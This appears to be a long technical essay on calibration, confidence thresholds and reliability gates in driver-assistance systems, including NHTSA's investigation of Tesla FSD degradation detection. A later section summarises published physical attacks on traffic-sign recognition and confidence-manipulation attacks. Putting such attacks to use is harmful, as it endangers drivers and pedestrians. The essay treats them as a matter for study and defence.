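Calibration could help developers choose a warning threshold for TriDrive that annoys drivers less, once they had corrected the scores for the lower rate of dangerous moments on the road. But reducing the expected calibration error (ECE) shouldn't be the main goal, because even an error of zero wouldn't help the probe tell dangerous moments from harmless ones.

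### Alarms with more than one level

Drivers in a study by Wang and colleagues suggested replacing text with symbols and colours coded for danger, and the researchers proposed varying the loudness in response to the drivers' comments. A system can vary these features to show how probable a hazard is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this idea in 1988 with "likelihood alarm displays". Their participants did a tracking task while checking a display of four numbers for a signal, and a simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was.

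Automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and the graded displays could help people divide their attention and make decisions without necessarily adding to their mental load. But the participants weren't driving, and a driver may have only a second or two to interpret an alarm's level.

The eye-camera example illustrates the possible benefit. The camera gives 288 warnings, of which 90 are correct, so a driver who hears the same chime each time knows only that it is right 31% of the time. In laboratory studies, people often respond slowly to alarms that are right less than half the time, or ignore them. Suppose a second, higher threshold divides the warnings into two levels:

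| Level | Warnings | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent chime | 75 | 60 | 80% |
| Quiet icon | 213 | 30 | 14% |

If drivers respond to half of the single-level warnings, they act on about 45 of the 90 eye closures that the camera detects. With two levels, they act on 60 if they respond to every urgent chime and ignore every icon. But if they used to respond to every single-level warning, switching to two levels reduces the number from 90 to 60. Graded alarms therefore help most when false alarms have already weakened compliance. Aviation researchers have also objected that a graded display could make pilots less responsive.

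A graded collision warning can also alert drivers earlier, because the probability of a collision usually rises as the situation develops. The quiet warning might start 3 seconds before impact and the urgent one at 1.5 seconds, which at 100 km/h is 83 and 42 metres. Drivers get an early cue without hearing a loud alarm for every situation that resolves itself. But if the lower threshold is too low, the quiet warning's icon will be on so often that drivers stop looking at it.

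Calibration affects drivers directly when alarms are graded. If the urgent level is supposed to mean an 80% chance of danger but is right only 40% of the time, drivers will learn to discount it. Developers can check the precision of each level separately, which is more useful here than an ECE averaged over all scores.

### Showing drivers how sure the system is

Unlike a single alarm threshold, a confidence display can show the driver how reliable the system is at the moment, even when it isn't giving a warning. This matters because drivers respond to warnings (compliance) and also treat silence as an all-clear (reliance). If they know that the camera can barely detect the lane, they can rely less on silence and watch the road more closely.

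Yang and colleagues studied a simple display of this kind, the lane symbol in production cars, and found no clear response from drivers. But the symbol often failed to flag poorly visible markings, and because it is small and silent, drivers may not have looked at it. The result is only weak evidence against a more accurate and more noticeable display.

Reading a percentage on a display takes the driver's eyes off the road, and a number that changes with every frame prompts repeated glances. This is one reason to leave numbers out, as *From Awareness to Intent* does. A driver also has to know what the number refers to. "90%" could mean that a collision is likely or that the system is confident the road is clear, and those call for opposite responses.

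Displaying uncertainty may also weaken compliance. Patibandla and Greer (2025), in *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment*, surveyed 115 people in the US and concluded that drivers are more likely to change their behaviour if they believe a monitoring system is accurate. People may act differently from their survey answers when a warning sounds, but if the conclusion is right, a low confidence score shown next to a warning could make drivers less likely to brake when they need to.

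Designers can reduce this conflict by showing uncertainty about the system's reliability before a hazard appears and keeping the warning simple. For example, a steady amber lane symbol could show that the camera has seen the markings poorly for the last few seconds, while a departure warning would sound as usual. The driver would have time to adjust to the amber symbol and wouldn't have to interpret a probability during an emergency.

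## When calibration does not carry over to new drivers, roads and software

Developers fit calibration maps and thresholds to recordings of particular drivers on particular roads, using one version of the model. A distribution shift is a difference between those recordings and the conditions in which people use the system. It can change how often the hazard occurs, what the sensors record, what counts as a hazard, or how the model scores its inputs.

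The eye camera from the earlier examples had a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%. It would have those rates if its raw scores followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for open eyes and 3.34 for closed ones, and the threshold were 2.05. The table keeps that threshold and changes one thing at a time:

| What changes | Example | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Warnings per 10,000 stretches | Precision |
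|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Eyes closed in 1% of stretches | 2% | 10% | 288 | 31% |
| Base rate | Eyes closed in 0.1% of stretches | 2% | 10% | 209 | 4% |
| Input conditions | Low sun moves both averages 0.5 closer to the threshold | 6% | 21% | 678 | 12% |
| Meaning of the label | Half-closed eyes now count as closed | 1.8% | 45% | 288 | 38% |
| Model | An update lowers every score by 1 | 0.1% | 39% | 73 | 84% |

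The fourth row adds another 100 hypothetical stretches in which eyes were half closed, and the camera gave a warning in 20 of them. A change in the base rate makes the calibration inaccurate without changing either error rate.

A manufacturer can count warnings without labelling any recordings. If the count rose from 288 to 678, the manufacturer would know that something had changed, but not what. If the definition of closed eyes changed instead, the count would stay at 288 because the camera would behave as before. The manufacturer would discover that the camera now misses 45% of the relevant cases only by labelling recordings again.

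The odds formula for enriched data corrects for a change in the base rate. For a change in the inputs, developers can instead give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that this weighting works only if the same input has the same chance of each label under the old and new conditions, and the calibration data cover the new conditions. For example, weighting cannot correct the calibration for drivers in dark sunglasses if the calibration data include no such drivers.

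Drowsiness labels are especially likely to differ in meaning because drowsiness has no single agreed measure. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) compared existing datasets and found that the physiological signs of drowsiness differed significantly with its cause. Objective ratings were also more sensitive than people's own ratings, so two detectors judged against different ratings could have different miss rates for the same drive. Because observers may also disagree, *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) represents a label as the distribution of the annotators' answers. If three out of five annotators call a driver drowsy, a majority label hides the disagreement, and a model that outputs 0.6 looks underconfident.

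### Calibration under shift since 2019

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared several methods for estimating uncertainty on images, text and online advertising data. For the main image tests, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling had a low calibration error on undistorted images, but the error grew considerably as the distortion increased. Ensembles of separately trained networks stayed better calibrated, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

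Later work has confirmed the problem. In one experiment in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a model trained on two collections of digits had about ten times the calibration error on a third. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted a temperature correction on clear satellite images and tested it on cloudy ones, where the calibration error was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after.

However, newer networks are not always overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent image networks were underconfident on familiar photographs, unlike the older networks behind the usual view. Distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offset this underconfidence, so moderate distortion improved the recent networks' calibration. Correcting their underconfidence on familiar images removed that offset. For one of them, temperature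 scaling made the calibration error 0.018 higher than without correction at the second-highest level of distortion, and 0.034 higher at the highest. The pattern may not hold for in-car cameras, since results from general photographs transferred poorly to the study's four medical datasets.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, looked for remedies by training 420 models on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to chest X-rays. They used natural shifts, such as a different scanner or region, instead of artificial distortions. For single models, the most effective remedy was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration data, at about a tenth of its size. This probably works because no answer is right for a texture, so the fitted correction lowers the model's confidence. Temperature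 scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a method designed for shift.

The extra caution often worsened calibration on familiar data. Driver-assistance systems mostly operate in familiar conditions, so developers would have to weigh better calibration in fog against worse calibration on an ordinary commute. The texture images also often made ensembles worse, and calibrating each network normally before averaging worked better.

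Evidence from road scenes is less favourable to ensembles. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested networks that label every pixel of a street image and found that averaging the predictions of several networks did not reliably correct their calibration under blur, noise or fog.

*Query2Uncertainty* offers a more targeted correction for the object detectors of automated vehicles, which work much like those behind collision warnings. It measures how closely the detector's internal representation of an object resembles those of correctly detected objects in the training data. The less familiar the object, the more the method can adjust its confidence. These are the detection calibration errors (D-ECE) for a camera-based detector, with a separate correction for each class of object:

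| | Familiar data | Artificial sensor faults | Fitted in Boston, tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Isotonic regression with familiarity | 3.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

Ordinary corrections helped more under sensor faults than the paper suggests when it describes them as close to useless. A single isotonic correction for all classes reduced the error only from 13.0% to 12.0%, but separate corrections for each class reduced it to 7.4%. Also measuring familiarity added little under sensor faults, though it helped considerably in the new city. The better of two ways to measure familiarity took 9 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, and the simpler one took 0.6 milliseconds with nearly the same result.

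Other recent papers also report gains. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) builds calibration into training, and its method had a lower error than most alternatives at every level of image distortion. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets the temperature according to how a confidence score ranks among the others. It claims robustness as long as a shift roughly preserves the order of the scores. Glare on a driver's glasses could break that condition by giving some wrong outputs the highest confidence.

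### Different drivers and scenarios in one monitor

Qiu and colleagues built a driver monitor that can withhold doubtful answers. They found that its fast model was reasonably calibrated on average, but that reliability was markedly lower in the hardest groups when they divided the test data by participant and scenario. Those groups were one participant in a scenario labelled "anger", another in "sadness" and a third in "fear".

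It can also be hard to tell from averages which version of a system is safer. Predicting the model's errors several steps ahead had reduced the share of high-demand cases accepted as low. In a stricter comparison by group, the version with these predictions did at least as well in 61 of 72 pairings, but its weighted average was slightly worse (7.3% against 7.1%). A minority of groups must therefore have lost more than the others gained.

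When Qiu and colleagues gave each scenario its own threshold, the share of high-demand cases accepted as low-demand rose from 5.1% to 6.6% for the gate with predictions, and from 7.2% to 7.6% for the gate without them. Small samples are a likely reason. If a scenario has only 60 high-demand cases for calibration, a 5% error rate means three cases, and one more or fewer changes the measured rate by 1.7 percentage points.

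The researchers also tested whether the system could warn before demand rose. In their recordings, most rises come near the start, so they assembled artificial sequences that change from low to high demand. With thresholds chosen for the best F1, every version warned almost all the time, with a false-alarm rate close to 100%. They then chose thresholds that limited false alarms on the validation data, but the limit did not carry over:

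| Forecasting model | False-alarm rate on test data | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 76% | 100% |
| Step-by-step prediction | 68% | 60% |

A third model still had a false-alarm rate of 100%. Qiu and colleagues accordingly don't claim that the system can give early warnings.

In a separate test, whole scenarios were left out of the training data. Balanced accuracy on the omitted scenarios was 75%, compared with 91% in the main test. Several of these scenarios contain only high or only low demand, so the figure roughly indicates how much the model relies on recognising the scenario.

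### A calibrated gate on the wrong road

A gate can fail on unfamiliar roads even if its calibration error is almost zero on familiar ones. In *Gating Before Commitment*, Xu and Sankar (2026) developed a gate whose output goes to an automated car's planning software, not to a driver. A small language model reads a text description of the traffic and estimates what another road user intends to do, such as pass or merge. The gate combines the model's uncertainty with any conflict between that intention and the predicted or planned movements, and blocks the manoeuvre if the smoothed result exceeds 0.35.

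On 4,000 examples of city driving, the language model's calibration error was only 0.008. The gate triggered falsely twice in nearly six minutes of similar driving without a conflict, or 0.34 times a minute. When Xu and Sankar ran the same system on eight minutes of highway footage, it triggered falsely 60 times, or 7.5 times a minute.

They call this comparison only indicative because the system made two decisions a second on the city recordings and ten a second on the highway. The false-trigger rate per decision rose from about 0.3% in the city to 1.3% on the highway, a factor of about four rather than 22. Even that factor is uncertain, because there were only two false triggers in the city.

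The causes of the increase are clearer than its size. The lane detector looked for a yellow centre line, which the highway footage lacks, and found lane markings in 4.5% of frames. The distance estimator fell back on a default horizon position. In 44 of the 60 false triggers, the language model classified another vehicle as blocking the road in dense traffic, with a median confidence of 0.84. A gate that rejected classifications below 0.8 would therefore have let through at least half of these 44. Checking whether the lane detector had found any markings would have been a much better test of reliability than the model's confidence.

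### Unequal errors across drivers

ALFIE's *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* (November 2026) summarises an audit that the company Catalink carried out for a European research project and presented at a scientific conference. The auditors tested five publicly available drowsiness models and one of their own on about 2,000 images of alert and drowsy drivers. They tested each model on the full image and on the face alone, for a total of 12 configurations. Five annotators recorded each driver's perceived ethnicity and gender, and whether the driver had glasses or facial hair.

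In every configuration, the highest F1 score for an ethnic group was between 27 and 42 points above the lowest, on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores for African and Middle Eastern drivers were most often among the lowest. Middle Eastern drivers were one of the largest groups in the test, so a small sample doesn't explain their low scores. Performance was significantly worse for drivers with glasses in nine configurations and for women in seven.

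The models performed significantly better on bearded drivers in nine configurations. A beard doesn't make tiredness easier to see, so ALFIE suggests that the models may have learned accidental patterns in their training images. The two models with the smallest average gaps between groups were close to guessing at random, so they performed about equally badly for every group.

One model missed 31% of drowsy women and 15% of drowsy men. A lower threshold for women could remove that difference, but its effect on false alarms depends on the cause of the difference. In the bell-curve example, the threshold would have to fall by 0.54. If women's scores were 0.54 lower whether they were drowsy or alert, the lower threshold would give them the same false-alarm rate as men. If their scores were lower only when they were drowsy, it would raise their false-alarm rate from 2% to about 6.6%, and only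 a better model could equalize the miss rates without that increase.

The audit tested single images and not the systems in production cars, where infrared cameras and persistence rules may change the size of the gaps. It also covers perceived ethnicity rather than skin tone, and has no results for age. The best-known evidence on skin tone comes from outside driving. The Gender Shades study, which ALFIE cites, found that commercial face-analysis software was wrong much more often for women with dark skin than for men with light skin. Age could matter because drooping eyelids lower the eye aspect ratio even in an alert driver. ALFIE reports that researchers studying drowsiness detection often acknowledge bias but rarely measure it.

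### Adjusting to the driver

Calibrating the system for each driver avoids assigning anyone to a group. Ersoy and colleagues record a driver's eyes for five seconds before the drive and set the cut-off at 75% of the average eye aspect ratio. A driver with a ratio of 0.30 gets a cut-off of 0.225, and one with 0.20 gets 0.15.

Personal cut-offs raised eye-state accuracy from 91.7% to 93.2%. The improvement came from fewer false alarms, as accuracy on open eyes rose from 89.0% to 98.9%. If the test images were the same, the share of closed eyes that the system missed must have risen from 5% to about 14%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that personal cut-offs separate open and closed eyes better than a lower fixed cut-off would.

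The driver's eyes must also look as they usually do during the five seconds. If a tired driver starts with half-lowered lids and a ratio of 0.24 instead of 0.30, the cut-off falls to 0.18, and the lids have to close further before the system reacts. Recalibrating at every start would build the tiredness into the baseline, but keeping an old baseline fails when someone else drives.

A system can instead adapt during the drive. *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a detector that does this using electrical signals from the brain, so a new driver needs no calibration session. But adapting without labels carries a similar risk, because the system may mistake a gradual decline in alertness for a trait of the new driver.

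Separate thresholds for different groups work best when the car can observe the condition directly. A camera can detect glasses or darkness, and developers can collect enough examples of each. To set thresholds by ethnicity or gender, the car would have to classify its driver, and it would apply the wrong threshold whenever it misclassified someone. More varied training data avoids this problem but costs more than adjusting a threshold.

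### Adjusting over time

Adaptive conformal methods keep moving the threshold in response to errors, so they don't need the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration data. For a target miss rate α, a simple version updates the threshold after each case that called for a warning:

new threshold = old threshold + γ (α − m)

Here m is 1 if the system missed the case and 0 if it caught it, and γ sets the step size. With a target of 5% and a γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.0095 and a correct warning raises it by 0.0005. One miss offsets 19 correct warnings, so the miss rate approaches 5% in the long run, even if conditions change.

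The threshold may adjust too slowly for a driver. If low sun requires it to fall by 0.2, the system needs at least 21 misses to lower it that far. A larger γ speeds this up but makes the threshold jump about in normal conditions. Like the fixed conformal threshold, this one puts no limit on false alarms.

A more basic obstacle is that the car needs feedback on whether its predictions were correct. A lane-keeping system can compare its prediction with the car's position a second later, but a drowsiness monitor seldom receives a signal that it missed a microsleep. If a system receives feedback on correct warnings but not on misses, the formula can only raise the threshold, which makes the system steadily less sensitive.

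Software updates are easier to manage, because the manufacturer knows when they happen. Developers can run the new model on the same labelled recordings and refit the calibration map before release. Keeping the old map can be worse than using none. Suppose the old model was overconfident and needed a temperature of 2, while the new one is underconfident and its outputs at 0.9 are right 95% of the time. The old map turns 0.9 into 0.75, so a threshold of 0.8 blocks all of these outputs.

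Published results can't replace this work. *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2025) reproduced several detectors on open data, and some of the results differed significantly from those in the original papers.

Old recordings are also of limited use if an update changes the camera's exposure or image processing, because they were made with the old settings. The developers then need new drives, and it takes many hours of driving to show that false alarms are rare. To be 95% confident that a system gives fewer than one false alarm in ten hours, they need about 30 hours of ordinary driving with no false alarms. They would need another 30 hours for each group of drivers or type of road for which they want the same assurance.

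## Errors that pass the gate: unseen hazards, blinded sensors and attacks

Developers can refit a threshold for new drivers or roads as long as the model still scores hazards higher than harmless scenes. That ordering sometimes fails. A detector may output nothing for a pedestrian, or give a high score to something unlike anything in its training data. An attacker may also move the score to the wrong side of the threshold.

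### Objects without a score

If an object detector draws no box around a pedestrian, the gate has no score to compare with the threshold. Raising the threshold only removes boxes, so it can cause more misses but can't prevent any.

Suppose a detector passes 1,000 pedestrians and draws no box around 30 of them:

| Threshold | No box | Box below the threshold | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
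| 0.3 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 110 | 140 |

No threshold gets the total below 30. The usual measures of calibration error for detectors also leave out these misses. To count them, engineers need recordings in which people or a better sensor have marked every pedestrian independently of the detector. Nobody labels ordinary driving this way, so a manufacturer may learn of such a miss only from a crash, or from a driver who braked hard when the system gave no warning.

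Some of the causes are geometric. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, part of the owner's manual for the company's most advanced driver-assistance system, warns that the system may not detect objects because something blocks a camera or because they are outside its field of view. Other causes affect the image itself, such as glare that washes out the car ahead. In both cases, it would be useful for the gate to use an estimate of how much of the road the detector could see, which can't be derived from the scores of the objects it found.

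### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

An overturned lorry lying across the road may look unlike anything in a detector's training data, yet the detector's confidence may still be high. In *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that a common kind of network becomes more confident the further an input is from its training data.

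A ReLU network is built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Within any region where the same units are active, the network is therefore a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many such regions, so an input that keeps moving away from the origin in the same direction eventually enters one that extends forever and stays in it. There, each class's logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rates, the largest logit's lead over the others keeps growing in almost every direction, and the probability of that class approaches 1.

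With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, a lead of 4 gives 0.98 and a lead of 8 gives 0.9997. Temperature scaling slows this rise in confidence but doesn't stop it. At a temperature of 2, a lead of 16 gives 0.9997.

The theorem is about inputs arbitrarily far away, but real pixels have limited brightness, so it doesn't prove that a network will be confident about the lorry. It also doesn't apply directly to networks that rescale their internal signals, as many recent ones do. But Hein and colleagues found the same behaviour in experiments with ordinary pixel values, where networks trained on one image collection were often highly confident about images from another. Training the networks to be unsure about noise reduced the problem but can't remove it entirely, because the theorem still applies to the trained network, which is still a ReLU network.

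Another option is to leave the network unchanged and add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compares many such methods on networks trained on everyday photographs. When the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, one of the strongest methods scored an unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a familiar one about 96% of the time, compared with about 85% when low confidence was used as the score. When the unfamiliar images resembled the training classes, the figures were only about 78% and 76%. This harder case is probably more important on the road, where an unfamiliar hazard is often a variation on something familiar, such as a person in a bulky costume.

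The benchmark also includes a harder task, in which familiar objects under changed conditions should still count as familiar. Performance drops because many methods react to the change in the image rather than to a new kind of object. For a driver-assistance system, this isn't obviously a mistake. If fog makes the detector unreliable, an alert about fog is useful even though every car in the picture is ordinary. Developers have to decide whether to detect new objects or unreliable outputs, and a method that is good at one may be poor at the other.

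Test data can also make these methods look better or worse than they are. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation*, checked several standard collections of supposedly unfamiliar images. In some, more than half the images contained an object from a familiar class.

### Tesla's degradation detection

Glare can produce both errors at once, by hiding a vehicle from the detector and making the image unlike the training data. A US investigation of Tesla concerns a function that should detect this and alert the driver.

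Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced a degradation detection system as part of the change. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the current stage of the investigation, defines the suspected defect as a failure to detect a degraded state in reduced visibility and to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA is assessing whether alerts give the driver enough time to respond.

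| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash with FSD engaged |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, of about 3.2 million vehicles |
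| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight of the answers |

The investigation began with four crashes. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* (CarComplaints.com), the fatal one involved a 2021 Model Y that hit a pedestrian, and the other three involved Model 3s. By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. It learned of seven from mandatory crash reports or the media and two from Tesla. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints. That isn't surprising, since a driver who gets no alert may not know there should have been one.

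In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. According to NHTSA's summary of the earlier stage, Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, where the system also failed to detect the degraded state or alerted the driver too late. In each of these further crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

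Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim even for those three, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts to it. It also implies that Tesla did not expect the update to make a difference in the other six. NHTSA is therefore concerned about both the original system and the updated one. When it upgraded the investigation, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

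Nine crashes can't show how often the function fails, because NHTSA selected cases where something had gone wrong, and there is no matching count of the times when FSD warned a driver about fog and the driver took over. NHTSA also believes that such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

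### Tesla's position

Most of Tesla's detailed position is confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that publishing the company's first set of answers would help competitors, and that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later reply that has no public version.

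In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", a camera technique that it said eliminates the degradation from glare. If this works as described, it would fix glare in the camera itself, but fog and dust would remain a problem because they block light before it reaches the camera. Tesla's manual states that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade FSD's performance, and it tells drivers to stay alert. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* adds that the car displays a message if a camera is obstructed or blinded.

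Tesla's advertising has been less cautious. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) lists a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions". The regulator asked Tesla whether each statement implies more capability than the system has. A driver who believes these posts has less reason to watch for fog, and so depends more on the degradation alert.

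In 2024, Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed*, from the Tesla enthusiast site Not Tesla App, may explain the change. It describes earlier versions that repeated a generic "degraded" warning several times in quick succession, with sounds that were more distracting than helpful. If that was the motive, Tesla had a real false-alarm problem. But a driver looking away from the screen can easily miss a silent yellow message, and it would have been better to make the detector more precise and keep the chime.

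### What NHTSA wants to know

Several of the 24 requests deal with thresholds. NHTSA asked for the confidence value that triggers each alert to the driver. It also asked for the classification threshold for two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", along with the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences, and how much of the data shows fog, glare or airborne dust. Another request covers every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless slowdowns in poor visibility, including whether the change led to more misses.

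NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver and to switch FSD off. Suppose the system needs three seconds to recognise glare and the driver needs another two to take over. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 140 metres before the driver acts. With those delays, even a detector that recognised every case of glare would alert the driver too late to avoid a stopped car 100 metres ahead.

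Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the confidence values that trigger alerts and on the trade-off between false and missed detections. Tesla can again ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, so the thresholds may never become public.

The investigation appears to still be open. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, and there are no reports of either. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes the investigation in the present tense. In that crash, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car, and the driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD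 was active or that poor visibility played a part.

Tesla has started to release version 15 of FSD. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, a Turkish newspaper report, describes a new image-processing network and better adaptation of speed to bad weather. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of safety-critical situations that require the driver to intervene, but has not explained how it calculated this. Even if the figure is right, it measures how well FSD drives and doesn't show whether the system detects situations it can't handle.

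### A failure of self-assessment

Degradation detection is a reliability gate for the cameras. When glare hides a vehicle ahead, the collision warning system has no detection to score and gives no warning, just as it would on an empty road. Only the reliability gate could alert the driver that the lack of a warning doesn't mean the road is clear.

Because FSD relies exclusively on cameras, the reliability gate probably has to assess the images using only the images themselves. Tesla hasn't published how its detector works, but in any such design, the conditions that cause errors in the perception model can also cause errors in the gate. An average detection rate may conceal this. Suppose a car drives into glare 1,000 times, the camera loses the vehicle ahead on 50 of those occasions, and the gate detects the glare on 900, or 90%. If the gate's errors were independent of the camera's, it would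 miss the glare on only about five of the 50 dangerous occasions. If it detected the glare on only 20 of those 50 and on 880 of the other 950, its overall rate would still be 90%, but the driver would get no alert on 30 of the dangerous occasions.

The number to ask for is therefore the share of missed vehicles for which the driver got a timely alert. A detection rate over all foggy or sunny drives is much easier to measure, because no one has to find the missed vehicles, but it is much less informative.

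### Attacks on labels and on confidence

Unlike glare, some misleading inputs are deliberate. Attacks on cameras fall roughly into those that make the system report something false and those that hide something real.

Altered signs and projected images have both fooled production equipment. Povolny and Trivedi (2020), in McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles*, slightly altered a 35 mph sign so that the cameras in two 2016 Teslas read it as 85 mph. The cars, on cruise control, began to speed up. A newer version of the camera was not fooled. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested a Tesla and an aftermarket warning device with images of signs and people. The Tesla treated some of them as real, and the device reported false speed limits even when an image appeared for only a fraction of a second.

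A minimum-confidence gate is a poor defence here because attackers usually aim for high confidence. Good calibration on ordinary signs doesn't help, because attackers choose inputs unlike the calibration data.

The most thorough test on commercial vehicles suggests that attacks are less dependable than laboratory studies imply. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, tested attacks from academic research on the sign recognition of several recent production cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car. Most did not carry over to other cars, and overall success was much lower than earlier papers suggest.

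One likely reason is a feature the researchers call spatial memorization. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position, even if later frames don't show it. To hide a sign, an attack therefore has to succeed in every frame until the car passes. If a sign is visible in 30 frames and the attack hides it in 90% of them, the chance of hiding it in all 30 is only about 4%, assuming the frames are independent. Real frames resemble one another, so the true chance is higher, but still well below 90%.

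The same memory makes it easier to insert a false sign. If an attack produces a false reading in only 10% of frames, the chance of at least one false reading in 30 frames is about 96%, and one may be enough for the system to store the sign. A persistence rule that requires detections in several frames before storing a sign would reduce this risk but would miss some real signs.

Attackers can also change a network's confidence without changing its label. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made small changes to images that lowered a network's confidence when it was right and raised it when it was wrong. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied attacks that push confidence in either direction. Lowered confidence is more worrying for a gated warning. If the confidence in "pedestrian" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and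 the threshold is 0.5, the gate blocks a correct warning. A test of accuracy wouldn't detect the attack, because the most probable label hasn't changed.

These calibration attacks are laboratory results on image classifiers, and there seem to be no publicly documented crashes from attacks on road signs. Low sun is a far more common threat for most drivers. A driver can check a displayed speed limit against the sign, which reduces the harm from a false reading as long as the car doesn't change speed on its own.

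### Input monitors

An input monitor checks the image before anyone relies on the detector's output. It can measure contrast, overexposed areas, or how closely the image resembles the network's training data. *Query2Uncertainty* measures this resemblance for single objects. An input monitor still works when the detector has found nothing, unlike a threshold on object scores.

Images unfamiliar enough to be dangerous are rare, so most of a monitor's flags will probably be false alarms, as with warnings of rare hazards. If every flag led to an "unavailable" message, drivers would soon ignore the message, and the manufacturer would be tempted to make it quieter.

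A monitor also can't flag an input that looks normal. In the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, the camera had a clear view of a driver facing forwards, but the system misidentified what she was looking at. An attacker can also design an input to look normal to both the detector and the monitor. Nassi and colleagues proposed a monitor that checks a sign's brightness, surface, surroundings and depth, and in their tests it distinguished projected signs from real ones almost perfectly. These four checks make an attack harder, but the tests can't rule out a successful attack by someone who knows about them.

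Some useful evidence comes from outside the image. A car can use the time, its position and its heading to calculate when it is about to drive into low sun. This evidence is available before the glare begins and would justify a lower threshold for the alert, although it doesn't prove that the camera is blinded.

### Cross-checks between sensors

Radar works in fog and glare, so it can detect a vehicle that a camera misses, but the benefit depends on how the system combines the two. If the camera misses 3% of vehicles ahead and the radar independently misses 10%, a system that warns when either detects a vehicle misses only 0.3%, but it also passes on the false alarms of both. A system that warns only when both detect a vehicle has few false alarms but misses 12.7%, about four times as many as the camera alone. BlueCruise's emergency braking also requires detection by both, which is one reason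 it may not respond to a stationary car at night.

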